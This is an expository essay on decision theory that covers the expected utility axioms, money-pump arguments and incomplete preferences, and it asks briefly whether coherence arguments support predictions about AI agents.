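# Incomplete preferences and money-pump arguments: what decision theorists had established before the debate on AI coherence

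## Preferences, expected utility and money pumps

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they should choose, when they are uncertain what their choices will lead to. Under its standard account, expected utility theory, we can assign each possible outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent ranks its options by their average utility, weighted by probability. Many people have preferences that fit no such numbers, and some of these preferences look sensible. Philosophers and economists who consider them irrational often rely on money pumps, which are sequences of offers in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022) defends money-pump arguments at book length in *Money-Pump Arguments*, taking the axioms of expected utility theory one at a time.

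### Preferences over prospects

Agents in this literature have preferences over prospects. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, and a prospect as a probability distribution over final outcomes. A raffle ticket with a one in ten chance of winning a car is a prospect. The car is a sure prospect, with only one possible outcome. Because a final outcome includes everything the agent cares about, winning the car fairly and winning it by cheating are different outcomes for someone who cares how she got it.

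One relation is basic. X ≿ Y means that X is at least as preferred as Y, and three further relations come from it by definition:

- strict preference, X ≻ Y: X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not;
- indifference, X ∼ Y: X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X both hold;
- a preferential gap, X ∥ Y: neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X holds.

Someone choosing between two identical tins of soup is indifferent. In Gustafsson's example of a gap, a person finds an apple and an orange too different in their qualities to compare. Neither person prefers one item to the other, so an observer cannot tell indifference from a gap by watching a single choice. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two prospects in a certain way if one were to compare them. A gap therefore exists only if the agent would still rank neither prospect at least as high as the other after comparing them, and not merely because the agent has yet to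 compare them.

### The four axioms

Let XpZ be a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z with probability 1 − p. Expected utility theory for prospects with finitely many possible outcomes follows from four axioms.

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two prospects X and Y, at least one is at least as preferred as the other (X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X). In other words, the agent has no preferential gaps. The person with the apple and the orange violates completeness.

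Transitivity requires that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. A coffee drinker who cares only about taste cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so she is indifferent within each pair. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. This violates Transitivity, which would require her to find one lump at least as good as three.

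Independence: if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ for every p strictly between 0 and 1. An agent that prefers X to Y keeps that preference when the same chance of some third prospect dilutes both. Suppose that someone prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, because he does not want to risk getting nothing. He also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since he now risks getting nothing either way. The second pair is just the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each side, yet his preference has turned round. (Theorists use several versions of Independence. This one is what Gustafsson calls the strong strict-preference version.)

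Continuity requires that if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ. A gamble between X and Z is therefore preferred to Y if the chance of Z is small enough, however bad Z is, and Y is preferred to the gamble if the chance of X is small enough, however good X is. A person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but would accept no risk of death, however small, for the second bar, violates Continuity.

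### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published axioms for utility in 1944, and later writers restated them in roughly the form above. The theorem that bears their names is an equivalence. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when there is a function u, from final outcomes to real numbers, such that for all prospects X and Y

X ≿ Y if and only if Σ X(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ Y(o)·u(o),

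where X(o) is the probability of outcome o in prospect X and the sums run over all outcomes. For prospects with infinitely many possible outcomes the theorem needs a further axiom.

One direction is easy to prove, namely that an agent that ranks prospects by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Completeness and Transitivity hold because one of any two real numbers is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive. Independence holds because the expected utility of XpZ is p times that of X plus (1 − p) times that of Z, so mixing X and Y with Z in the same proportion shrinks the difference between them but never reverses it. Continuity holds because the expected utility of XpZ moves smoothly from that of Z to that of X as p rises.

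The other direction requires a way of finding the numbers. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) gives an example that shows why they are needed. A congressman called Wright has introduced a bill for federal aid to education that withholds the money from school districts practising racial discrimination. He most wants the full bill to pass, but would rather it passed without the anti-discrimination clause than failed. The weakened bill is practically certain to pass, while the full bill has one chance in three. His ranking and his estimate of the chances do not settle whether he should press for the full bill, because that also depends on how much better he thinks the weakened bill is than defeat.

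To measure this, give the full bill utility 1 and defeat utility 0, and ask Wright to compare the weakened bill for sure with a lottery that yields the full bill with probability p and defeat otherwise. By Continuity he prefers the lottery when p is close enough to 1 and the weakened bill when p is close enough to 0. Transitivity and Independence ensure that he changes over only once as p rises. At the changeover he prefers neither, so by Completeness he is indifferent, and the value of p at that point is the utility of the weakened bill. If it is 0.6, he should take the weakened bill, because pressing for the full one has an expected utility of only one third. If it is 0.2, he should press. Independence then carries the method over to more complicated prospects, by letting the theorist replace each outcome in a prospect with the simple lottery that Wright holds equal to it. (The choice of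 1 and 0 is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.)

This step relies on completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences might prefer the lottery when p is above 0.7, prefer the weakened bill when p is below 0.4, and in between neither prefer one to the other nor be indifferent. No single number then gives the weakened bill's position on the scale.

A theorem of this kind, called a representation theorem, shows that preferences with a certain structure have a certain numerical description. It does not require Wright to calculate averages or to want utility as he might want votes, and it does not imply that he ought to satisfy the axioms or that he will. Davidson and colleagues treated these last two questions separately. They held that, as norms, such axioms can at best state necessary conditions for rational preference, much as logic supplies necessary conditions for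 rational belief. An investigator cannot use the axioms to predict behaviour until he has decided what counts as a preference. An economist might take a man's willingness to work longer for x than for y as conclusive evidence that he prefers x, whereas a psychologist might simply ask him. *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* (Davidson and Suppes, 1956) pointed out that prediction is also difficult because von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms contain numerical probabilities but provide no behavioural test for them. Davidson and Suppes therefore devised a theory that lets an experimenter measure a subject's probabilities and utilities separately.

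### The dean and the three contracts

So a reason to obey the axioms has to come from elsewhere. The 1955 paper contains the first published money pump and credits the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. (According to Gustafsson, the name "money pump" dates from 1965.) In its example, an academic can have one of three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige outweighs a small difference in salary. But he prefers C to A, because a $1,000 difference is enough to outweigh rank. Each preference has a respectable reason, but together they form a cycle, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

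In Gustafsson's retelling, the academic already holds contract A when the dean calls him in. The dean hints that C might be available for a payment, and the academic gives him $20 to swap A for C. He then pays another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. He now has the contract he started with and has lost $60, and the dean is hinting at C again. In the original, a "cynical department head" charges Mr. S. $25 each time to move him from assistant to associate to full professor. As Mr. S. starts to walk away, the department head remembers that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor.

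Before they introduced the bribes, Davidson and colleagues made a simpler objection to Mr. S. They proposed that a rational choice selects an alternative to which the agent prefers no other. Mr. S. cannot make such a choice, because whichever contract he picks, he prefers another. Gustafsson thinks it unclear whether Davidson and colleagues meant the bribes to prove anything about sure losses or only to bring out the regret that would follow any choice. The simpler objection does not apply to someone with a preferential gap between an apple and an orange, because she can take either without passing up anything she prefers. Any case against her has to come from a sequence of choices.

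The 1955 paper allowed that a rational person may be unable to rank everything. It asked whether it makes sense to say that the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*, and accepted that alternatives from different categories may be incomparable. Its comparability axiom covers only the alternatives in a given set, and the paper suggested reading the axiom as a limit on which sets the theory applies to. It was stricter about transitivity. Suppose that a man finds each item in a long series equal in value to the next, yet thinks the first better than the last. Like the coffee drinker, he will exchange the first for the last through a chain of even swaps, which the paper argued is inconsistent with his belief that the first is better.

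Money pumps are related to an older kind of argument about belief, now known as a Dutch book. A person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can find each of several bets acceptable and yet be certain to lose overall. Gustafsson traces this kind of argument to work by Frank Ramsey published in 1931.

### From a loss to a charge of irrationality

To turn the story of the dean into an argument, we need to explain what is wrong with losing the $60. According to Gustafsson, a money-pump argument for a supposed requirement of rationality must describe a possible situation in which an agent who violates that requirement, but is otherwise rational, pays for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices it will face. This last condition excludes many swindles, because losing money to someone who knows more than you do need not be irrational. It also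 means that an academic who foresees all three of the dean's offers can stop partway through the cycle. The serious versions of the argument therefore use sequences of offers designed for agents with foresight.

The money-pump argument relies on several premises. The first is that if the academic prefers A to B, he should also prefer some slightly worse version of A to B. Gustafsson calls such a version a souring of A and writes it A⁻. It is certainly worse than A in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same, so A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B. What the agent gives up need not be money, and should not be if he does not care about money. Without this premise, an agent could escape every pump by refusing to give up anything. If the goods come only in indivisible units, the argument can use a small chance of having to give one up.

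Gustafsson also assumes that what is rational at a decision point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, a principle called Decision-Tree Separability. When the dean makes his third offer, the fact that the academic once held A without paying should therefore not affect the choice. This assumption is among the most disputed in the field, because an agent that sticks to a plan for its own sake rejects it.

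The verdict of irrationality rests on what Gustafsson calls the Principle of Unexploitability, which says that it is irrational to pay, knowingly and in a currency one cares about, for what one could have kept for free. This principle shows only that the sequence of choices is irrational. To extend the verdict to the preferences, he adds that if a combination of preferences forces an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation, that combination is irrational in every situation, since whether someone is rational should not depend on whom he happens to meet.

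This last premise answers the objection that hardly anyone will ever face such a series of offers. Gustafsson does not assume that money pumps are likely to arise or argue that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects. His argument therefore supports a claim about what preferences an agent ought to have, but it does not show whether an agent with irrational preferences will actually lose anything, or how much.

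The four axioms are also not equally well supported. Gustafsson's argument for Completeness uses none of the others, but his argument for Transitivity assumes Completeness, and his argument for Independence assumes both. His argument for Continuity assumes all three, and he claims only that it is "almost a money-pump argument". If the argument for Completeness fails, most of the case for the other three axioms needs different assumptions.

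Writers on AI risk later used arguments like these to predict that a capable agent will not leave itself open to such losses, and so will behave as if it maximised expected utility. By then, decision theorists had been testing the steps of that inference for decades, particularly for agents with incomplete preferences. Which steps held up, and do they support a prediction about AI systems?

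## Incomplete preferences and how they differ from indifference

Someone with a preferential gap between two options may behave just like someone who is indifferent between them, taking one without preferring it to the other. A sceptic could therefore suspect that a gap is just indifference. Philosophers usually answer with the small-improvement argument, which considers what happens when one option becomes slightly better.

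### The small-improvement argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* takes its main example from Joseph Raz's book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). A person can have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. After thinking it over, she prefers neither. The law firm then adds $1,000 to its offer. She certainly prefers the improved law career to the original one, since nothing else about it has changed, yet she still does not prefer it to the career in music. Had she been indifferent at the start, the $1,000 should have settled the matter, just as a coin tips a balanced pair of scales. (Raz wrote of one career being better than another, and the $1,000 comes from a similar case by the philosopher Ruth Chang, but the argument works in the same way for preferences.)

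Write L for the career in law, C for the clarinet and L⁺ for law with the extra $1,000. In the form given by Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, the argument has these premises:

1. She does not prefer L to C, and she does not prefer C to L.
2. She prefers L⁺ to L.
3. She does not prefer L⁺ to C.
4. If she prefers L⁺ to L and is indifferent between L and C, then she prefers L⁺ to C.

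If she were indifferent between L and C, premises 2 and 4 would imply that she prefers L⁺ to C, which contradicts premise 3. So she is not indifferent. By premise 1 she also has no preference between L and C, so she has a preferential gap, L ∥ C.

The first three premises describe one person, while premise 4 is a general principle that follows from Transitivity. If L⁺ ≻ L and L ∼ C, then L⁺ ≿ L ≿ C, so L⁺ ≿ C. But C ≿ L⁺ cannot also hold, because together with L ≿ C it would give L ≿ L⁺, which contradicts premise 2.

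Ronald de Sousa had published a version in 1974. In his example, a woman seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000, so a tempter raises his offer to $1,500 to give her a clear preference. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, but she does not prefer $1,500 to her virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a hint of the idea in a 1954 book by the statistician Leonard Savage, and a version in a 1958 paper by R. Duncan Luce, who credited it to Howard Raiffa.

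The same test works with a pay cut instead of a rise. Our chooser prefers L to L⁻, the law career with $1,000 less, but she does not prefer the clarinet to L⁻. Gustafsson distinguishes a gap from indifference by this insensitivity to sourings. He argues that without some such difference, the distinction would have no practical content. If we took an agent that satisfies expected utility theory and relabelled all its indifferences as gaps, it would violate Completeness but be no easier to exploit. He therefore stipulates that a gap must remain after at least some souring of at least one option. If every souring removes a supposed gap, he treats it as indifference.

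He also makes the substantive assumption that a rational agent's insensitivity is symmetrical. If the gap remains after a cut in the lawyer's pay, it should also remain after some cut in the clarinettist's, because whatever makes the careers hard for her to compare should still do so after a small loss on either side. The assumption is difficult to apply if someone cannot compare existing with never having existed, because it is hard to see what a slightly worse version of never having existed would be. Gustafsson sets such cases aside by restricting the theory to outcomes that could arise in decisions the agent might face. A gap also does not have to remain after every change. For example, an extra $1 million might well persuade our chooser to become a lawyer.

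### Giving up Transitivity instead

Raleigh objects that the argument can be reversed. If we keep the first three premises but assume Completeness instead of premise 4, the chooser is indifferent between L and C, because she prefers neither. She prefers L⁺ to L but not to C, so premise 4 and Transitivity are both false. Her three attitudes are inconsistent with the two axioms together, and the example does not by itself show which axiom to reject. De Sousa had already noticed that the woman's answers violate the transitivity of indifference if we read them as indifference, but he wrote only that he "would prefer to say" that her alternatives are incomparable.

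The coffee drinker who cares only about taste shows that Raleigh's point is serious. She has no preference between one lump of sugar and two, prefers three lumps to one, and does not prefer three to two. These preferences fit premises 1 to 3, with three lumps as the improved version of one. She cannot taste any difference between one lump and two, so it would be odd to conclude that they are too different for her to compare. The natural description is that she is indifferent between them and that Transitivity fails.

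The chooser in the career case might simply be unable to register small differences in value, and a second pay rise can help to test this. Suppose that she notices a difference only when it exceeds some fixed threshold. Since she does not prefer the clarinet to law at the original salary, the clarinet is at most one threshold better. She does prefer law with $1,000 more to law at the original salary, so it is more than one threshold better. Law with $2,000 more is better by more than one further threshold, for the same reason. That puts it more than two thresholds above law at the original salary, and so more than one above the clarinet. She should therefore prefer it to the clarinet. If the second $1,000 leaves her as undecided as the first did, this kind of poor discrimination does not explain her attitudes. A defender of intransitive preferences could still offer other explanations, such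 as that different features of the options become important in different comparisons.

Evidence about how people answer does little to support premise 4. Raleigh cites a study by Messerli and Reuter (2016) that put hard cases to people, and whose results suggest that a significant majority would violate Transitivity. A defender of gaps also cannot appeal to the usual money-pump arguments for Transitivity, since they assume Completeness, the axiom she denies. Raleigh has a weak intuition that Transitivity is closer to the ordinary idea of rational choice. But he objects that the small-improvement argument can persuade only people who already have this intuition or some better reason for the same view.

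Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza raised a different objection in 2010. As the thesis *Essays on value, preference and freedom* summarises it, there may be reasons to believe each premise, but these reasons conflict, so they do not add up to a reason to believe all the premises together. For example, a thermometer reading of −5° is a reason to believe that it is freezing outside, and an engineer's statement that the thermometer is broken is a reason to believe that it is broken, but together they are not a reason to believe both claims. In *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011), Erik Carlson replied that changing one of the premises removes the conflict.

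The later paper *Small amendment arguments* treats the small-improvement argument as one of three related arguments and derives the exact rationality conditions under which they reveal incompleteness. It also denies that such incompleteness must be a problem for rational choice. So even a successful small-improvement argument would show only that preferences can be incomplete, not whether incomplete preferences are rational.

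### Incommensurable, incomparable, undecided, unsure

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, observes that philosophers have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Here it means that two values have no common unit. Someone may be sure that porridge makes a better breakfast than cereal but have no answer to how much better it is. This is compatible with Completeness, which requires only a ranking. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not require a common unit at the start either. Congressman Wright had none for comparing a bill with its defeat, but his preferences over lotteries supplied one.

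Incomparability in value is a stronger condition, which holds when neither of two options is better, they are not equally good, and no other positive relation holds between their values. Raz and the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia use "incommensurable" for something close to this, which is one source of the confusion. A claim of incomparability must also specify the respect in which the options are compared, since the two careers may be incomparable overall and yet easy to rank by salary.

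Options can be comparable even if they realise different kinds of value, and even if the chooser feels that either choice means losing something the chosen option cannot replace. The philosopher James Griffin pointed out that people also have this feeling when the comparison is easy. A person who much prefers vanilla may take two scoops of vanilla over one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate.

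Incomplete preferences are a fact about an agent, whereas incomparability is a supposed fact about the options' value. Our chooser could believe that law and music are incomparable in value and still prefer music because she has a taste for it. She could also believe that there is a truth about which career is better, but have no preference because she has no opinion on which one it is.

Not knowing one's own preferences differs from both indifference and incompleteness. A person may not know which of two flats she prefers until she imagines living in each, and then find that she preferred the second all along. Her preferences were complete, but she did not know what they were.

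### Four explanations of a hard comparison

Raz accepts that, in the career case, law is neither better than music, nor worse, nor equally good, and he concludes that the two are incomparable. Reasons don't settle the choice between them, so someone who chooses does so by exercising her will. The choice need not be objectionably arbitrary, because she has good reasons for either career. If a justified choice is one that is no worse than any alternative, both choices are justified.

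Raz also argued that some relationships depend on incomparability. A man offered a large sum to leave his wife for a month will probably be indignant, partly because weighing her company against money is incompatible with being that sort of companion to her. Raz denies that companionship is worth more than any sum, because then people who gave it up for money would be acting against reason, and he thinks they need not be. If he is right, an agent might leave certain things unranked on principle. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

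Chang argues that two options can be on a par, which is a fourth way of being comparable alongside better, worse and equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their achievements are too different for them to be exactly equal. To show that they are still comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that begins with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. The last sculptor is therefore comparable with Mozart. She argues that a small difference in one dimension cannot turn comparability into incomparability between such different items. So every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart.

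Parity would matter for choice because Chang holds that a choice can be objectively rational only if some positive relation holds between the options. If law and music were incomparable, no choice between them could be rational in that sense, but if they are on a par, the chooser may pick either. However, the argument for parity has a weak point, which is that it relies on a long chain of small steps. Similar reasoning would prove that nobody ever goes bald, since losing a single hair never makes a man with a full head of hair bald.

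Even if parity exists, preferences might still be complete. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, X is better than Y if rationality requires preferring X to Y, and the two are on a par if rationality permits preferring either one to the other. Two rational people with complete preferences could then rank careers in law and music in opposite ways, even though the careers are on a par. Gustafsson has questioned this separation of value from preference, arguing that if Chang's argument works for values, it should also yield a fourth preference relation.

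John Broome and others explain hard comparisons by vagueness. "Better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. It may be neither true nor false that law is better than music, even though one of the three ordinary relations holds between them. This view needs no special assumption, since everyone already accepts that ordinary words are vague, and vagueness seems enough to explain our hesitation. It also undermines the small-improvement argument, which requires it to be false that the improved law career is better than the clarinet. Perhaps we can say only that it is not clearly true. Espinoza made this objection in *The small improvement argument* (2008), arguing that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy due to vague comparatives.

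Broome also argues that vagueness and incomparability cannot exist together. His example is a series of law careers with ever higher pay, from one clearly worse than a career playing the clarinet to one clearly better. If the careers in the middle are incomparable with music, the edges of this middle zone should be blurred, since no single dollar could mark the boundary. At a salary on the blurred upper edge, it is false that music is better than law, but not false that law is better than music. Broome's "collapsing principle" implies that if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. So law is better at that salary, and the case was never borderline. The same reasoning removes every borderline case and leaves the zone with sharp edges, which is hard to believe. Broome concludes that there is no zone of incomparability and that it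 is instead vague which of the middle careers are better than music.

The argument depends entirely on the collapsing principle, which counterexamples have weakened, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Suppose a director needs someone tall for a part, and height beyond that makes no difference. Ann is clearly tall and Beth is a borderline case. It is false that Beth is better for the part. Whether Ann is better is indeterminate, because they are equally suitable if Beth counts as tall. Yet the principle implies that Ann is definitely better.

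The last explanation is uncertainty about a complete ranking. Donald Regan argued in 1989 that a fully rational person would never judge both that a law career is neither better nor worse than a music career and that an improved law career is still not better. She should judge only that she is uncertain whether law is better than, worse than or exactly as good as music. The improvement does not change her mind because it is too small to resolve that uncertainty. Similarly, if two distant hills look about the same height, learning that someone has laid a brick on top of one does not tell you which is higher, although one of them may well be.

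This explains why she does not know which career is better, but not why she has no preference. Expected utility theory covers choices under uncertainty, so she can still form a preference by estimating how good each career is likely to be. If the two estimates are exactly equal, another $1,000 should make her prefer law, just as the brick slightly improves the odds for anyone betting on the taller hill. To keep Completeness, a defender of this view has to add that she ranks the two uncertain prospects but does not know what her ranking is. Derek Parfit resisted any appeal to ignorance. He thought that some comparisons are imprecise in themselves, and that this imprecision would be "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

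### What economists said about the axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced Completeness cautiously. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, quote them asking the reader to accept "for the moment" the picture of an individual with complete preferences, who can tell which of any two events he prefers. Savage made the comparability of any two acts part of his first postulate. Yet according to Gustafsson and Espinoza, whom Raleigh cites, Savage was also the first to suggest slightly improving one of two options when a subject seems indifferent between them. This offers a way to distinguish someone who is content with either option from someone who cannot decide, since both may give the same answer.

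In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume that any two alternatives are comparable. He thought Completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms. In his view it describes real people inaccurately, as the others do, but unlike them it is also hard to accept as a norm.

Gustafsson retells an example of Aumann's. Suppose you like tea better than coffee, and you can have either a cup of cocoa or a lottery that gives you coffee with probability p and tea otherwise. You prefer the cocoa when p is high and the lottery when p is low. Under the four axioms, you would switch at one exact probability, as Wright did, and the slightest change in p from there would restore a preference. But there need not be any such point. You might, for illustration, prefer the lottery whenever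 p is below 0.4 and the cocoa whenever p is above 0.6, with a gap at every probability in between. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.51 would then make the lottery slightly worse for you without settling the choice, which is the same effect as the lawyer's $1,000. Theorists who followed Aumann often describe such an agent with a set of utility functions instead of a single one.

Psychologists' experiments add some indirect evidence that the changeover point may not exist. Cailloux and Destercke define a preference as an attraction that stays the same over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes of context. They cite a study by Tversky and colleagues in which subjects considered two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up costing $750,000 a year and a partial one costing $250,000. The experimenters asked 104 people to choose, and 48 per cent chose the full clean-up. They asked 170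 others for the figure that would make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 12 per cent of the answers implied a preference for the full clean-up. If the method of asking can reverse the answer, many people presumably had no settled preference about the beach. On another definition, however, they had a complete ranking each time, and the question changed it.

Other researchers have looked for behaviour that would reveal a gap in preferences more directly. In an experimental approach described by Cailloux and Destercke, Danan and Ziegelmeyer count two options as incomparable for a person who would pay a small amount to postpone the decision. A person who has a complete ranking but does not yet know it might also pay for time to think, so the test does not distinguish a gap from ignorance. It does help to distinguish a gap from indifference, since someone content with either option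 has little reason to pay for a delay.

### Preferences as dispositions

A common objection to Completeness is that nobody could have an opinion about every pair of options. Economists sometimes give a version of this objection as a reason for allowing incomplete preferences. For example, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) do not assume Completeness in *Constructive Decision Theory*, and they note that the set of possible acts is potentially huge and may contain acts the decision maker will never consider.

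Gustafsson can answer that completeness does not require an infinite memory, because he views preferences as dispositions. A pocket calculator uses a small procedure to produce each sum when it is needed, rather than storing the sum of every pair of numbers. An agent can likewise have complete preferences over a vast range of prospects if it has some procedure that would rank any two of them on comparison. A woman who has never compared being a lawyer with being a lighthouse keeper may therefore already prefer being a lighthouse keeper.

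The same account makes it harder to explain gaps away as ignorance. Suppose there is a truth about whether law or music would be better for our chooser, but no amount of comparing would lead her to rank them. On Gustafsson's definition, she then neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them, whatever that truth is. If further thought would produce a ranking, she already has a preference but hasn't discovered it. Blume and colleagues suggest that a set of utility functions can represent someone's lack of confidence in her own tastes, perhaps because she has had no time to think them through. Whether that person has gaps in Gustafsson's sense depends on what she would conclude if she had the time.

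The beach experiment is more troublesome for this account. Many of those subjects may have been disposed to rank the full clean-up higher if they compared the programmes by choosing, and lower if they compared them by naming a price. How such a person would rank the two programmes then depends on how she compares them, and a dispositional account needs a way to decide which comparison, if either, reveals her preference.

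## Representing incomplete preferences and choosing with them

An agent can violate Completeness and still satisfy the other axioms of expected utility theory, with one adjustment to Continuity. A set of utility functions describes such an agent. Each function ranks every prospect by its expected utility, and the agent has a preference between two prospects only where the functions agree.

### Several utility functions at once

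Let U be a set of utility functions. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, call U a multi-representation of an agent's preferences if, for all prospects X and Y,

X ≿ Y if and only if every u in U gives X at least as much expected utility as Y.

The other relations follow by definition. The agent prefers X to Y if no function gives X a lower expected utility than Y and at least one gives it a higher one. She is indifferent if every function gives them the same expected utility. She has a preferential gap if one function ranks X higher and another ranks Y higher. If U contains only one function, there are no gaps and the formula reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

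Von Neumann and Morgenstern envisaged something similar, with a list of numbers in place of a single utility, but they did not develop it. Aumann's 1962 theory was the first systematic one, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the best-known theorem in 2004. They assumed that every prospect is at least as preferred as itself, that Transitivity holds, and that X ≿ Y exactly when XpZ ≿ YpZ, which is a version of Independence. They also assumed that weak preferences survive limits. In other words, if each prospect in one sequence is at least as preferred as its counterpart in another, and the two sequences converge on X and Y, then X ≿ Y. Preferences that meet these conditions have a multi-utility representation. (There may be infinitely many outcomes, as long as they form what mathematicians call a compact metric space.)

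An agent with a multi-utility representation satisfies Transitivity and Independence because each utility function satisfies them separately, and so the rankings on which all the functions agree do too. The proof of the converse treats each prospect as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the outcomes. By Independence, whether X is at least as preferred as Y depends only on the direction from Y to X, so the directions of weak preference form a cone. If X is not at least as preferred as Y, the direction from Y to X lies outside the cone, and a flat surface can separate the two. The tilt of this surface gives each outcome a utility, and on those utilities Y has higher expected utility than X. The set U consists of one such function for each failed comparison.

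Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom is too strong for some of these agents and has to be weakened. Suppose that X scores higher than Y on one function and the same on another. If we mix into X even a tiny chance of something worse than Y on both functions, the mixture scores lower than Y on the second function, so the agent no longer prefers it to Y. With finitely many outcomes, it is enough to require that Y ≿ Z whenever every mixture of X and Y with any chance of X is preferred to Z. McCarthy and colleagues proved that this weaker condition is not always enough when there are infinitely many outcomes.

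### Four jobs

Suppose that two utility functions represent the preferences of the chooser who could not rank law and music, one giving more weight to income and the other to artistic satisfaction. Besides the two careers, she can choose the soured law career with lower pay, or a compromise job as legal adviser to an orchestra.

| Job | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Law (L) | 10 | 4 |
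| Soured law (L⁻) | 9 | 3 |
| Clarinet (C) | 4 | 10 |
| Compromise (M) | 6 | 6 |

Both functions rank law above soured law, so L ≻ L⁻. The first function ranks law above the clarinet and the second ranks it below, so L ∥ C. Lowering the lawyer's pay reverses neither ranking, so L⁻ ∥ C as well. The two functions also give opposite rankings of the compromise job and each of the other three, so she ranks only one of the six pairs of jobs.

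A single function could not describe her. If we averaged the two columns, law and the clarinet would tie at 7 and soured law would fall to 6. She would then prefer the clarinet to soured law, which she does not. (It would also be a mistake to read the 10 in the first column as the same amount of anything as the 10 in the second, because each function has its own arbitrary scale.)

The theorem allows both functions to belong to one person, such as someone who weighs income against art and has no exact rate of exchange between them. The functions might also belong to separate agents. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) notes economic examples in which the decision maker is in fact several agents, each with a utility function. *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay on an AI forum, similarly describes one agent as a committee whose members can veto a trade.

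### Gaps that come from beliefs

So far the probabilities have been fixed and only the agent's tastes have been incomplete. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley developed a theory for agents whose beliefs are incomplete. It represents an agent by one utility function and a set of probability distributions, and X ≿ Y when X has at least as much expected utility as Y under every distribution in the set.

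Suppose someone is choosing between a steady job, with a utility of 5 for her, and a job at a start-up, with a utility of 10 if the firm survives and 0 if it fails. She thinks the firm's chance of survival is between 0.4 and 0.7 but can't be more precise. The start-up job's expected utility is then between 4 and 7, so she has a preferential gap between the jobs even though she knows exactly how much she would like each outcome. According to Blume and colleagues, who cite David Schmeidler, such a set of probabilities can measure her lack of confidence in her estimates.

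Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane allowed both kinds of incompleteness in 1995. For X to be at least as good as Y, it must then have at least as high an expected utility under every admissible pair of a probability distribution and a utility function. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) prices assets using a version in which any distribution can be paired with any function, so three distributions and two functions give six comparisons.

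This separation of beliefs from tastes is harder to justify when preferences are incomplete. A utility function is state-dependent if the value of an outcome varies with the state of the world, as an umbrella is worth more when it rains. *The shape of incomplete preferences*, by Robert Nau, shows that if we drop both Completeness and the usual axiom against state-dependence, preferences are represented by a set of probabilities paired with state-dependent utilities. To rule out state-dependence, Nau needs a stronger version of that axiom than the standard theory does.

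### What an agent with gaps may choose

An agent with complete preferences can choose something at least as preferred as every alternative. None of the four jobs meets that standard for our chooser, so she has to combine her preferences with some other rule for choosing.

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, recommended maximality, the rule of choosing an option to which one prefers no other. Mr. S. could not follow it because, whichever of his three contracts he chose, he preferred another of them. Among the four jobs, maximality forbids soured law, since she prefers the full-pay law job, and permits the other three. If the full-pay law job is no longer on offer, the rule permits soured law too.

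The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility. He regarded an agent like our chooser as having an unresolved conflict between several ways of valuing her options. She may choose an option only if it is best on at least one admissible weighting of these valuations. Let w be the weight on the first function and 1 − w the weight on the second. Law then scores 4 + 6w, the clarinet scores 10 − 6w, and the compromise job always scores 6. Either law or the clarinet scores at least 7 whatever w is, so the compromise job is never best and she may not choose it.

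She could defend the compromise job by saying that she prefers neither of the other careers to it. Levi's rule itself permits the job when law is the only alternative, because the job is better on the second function, and when the clarinet is the only alternative, because the job is better on the first. The rule forbids the job only when both careers are available. So her pairwise preferences do not always determine what E-admissibility permits. The verdict can also depend on which weightings count as admissible. If the compromise job scored 8 on both functions, it would be best on neither, but it would beat law and the clarinet on an equal weighting. Adding the intermediate weightings to the set would then make the job permissible without changing any of her preferences.

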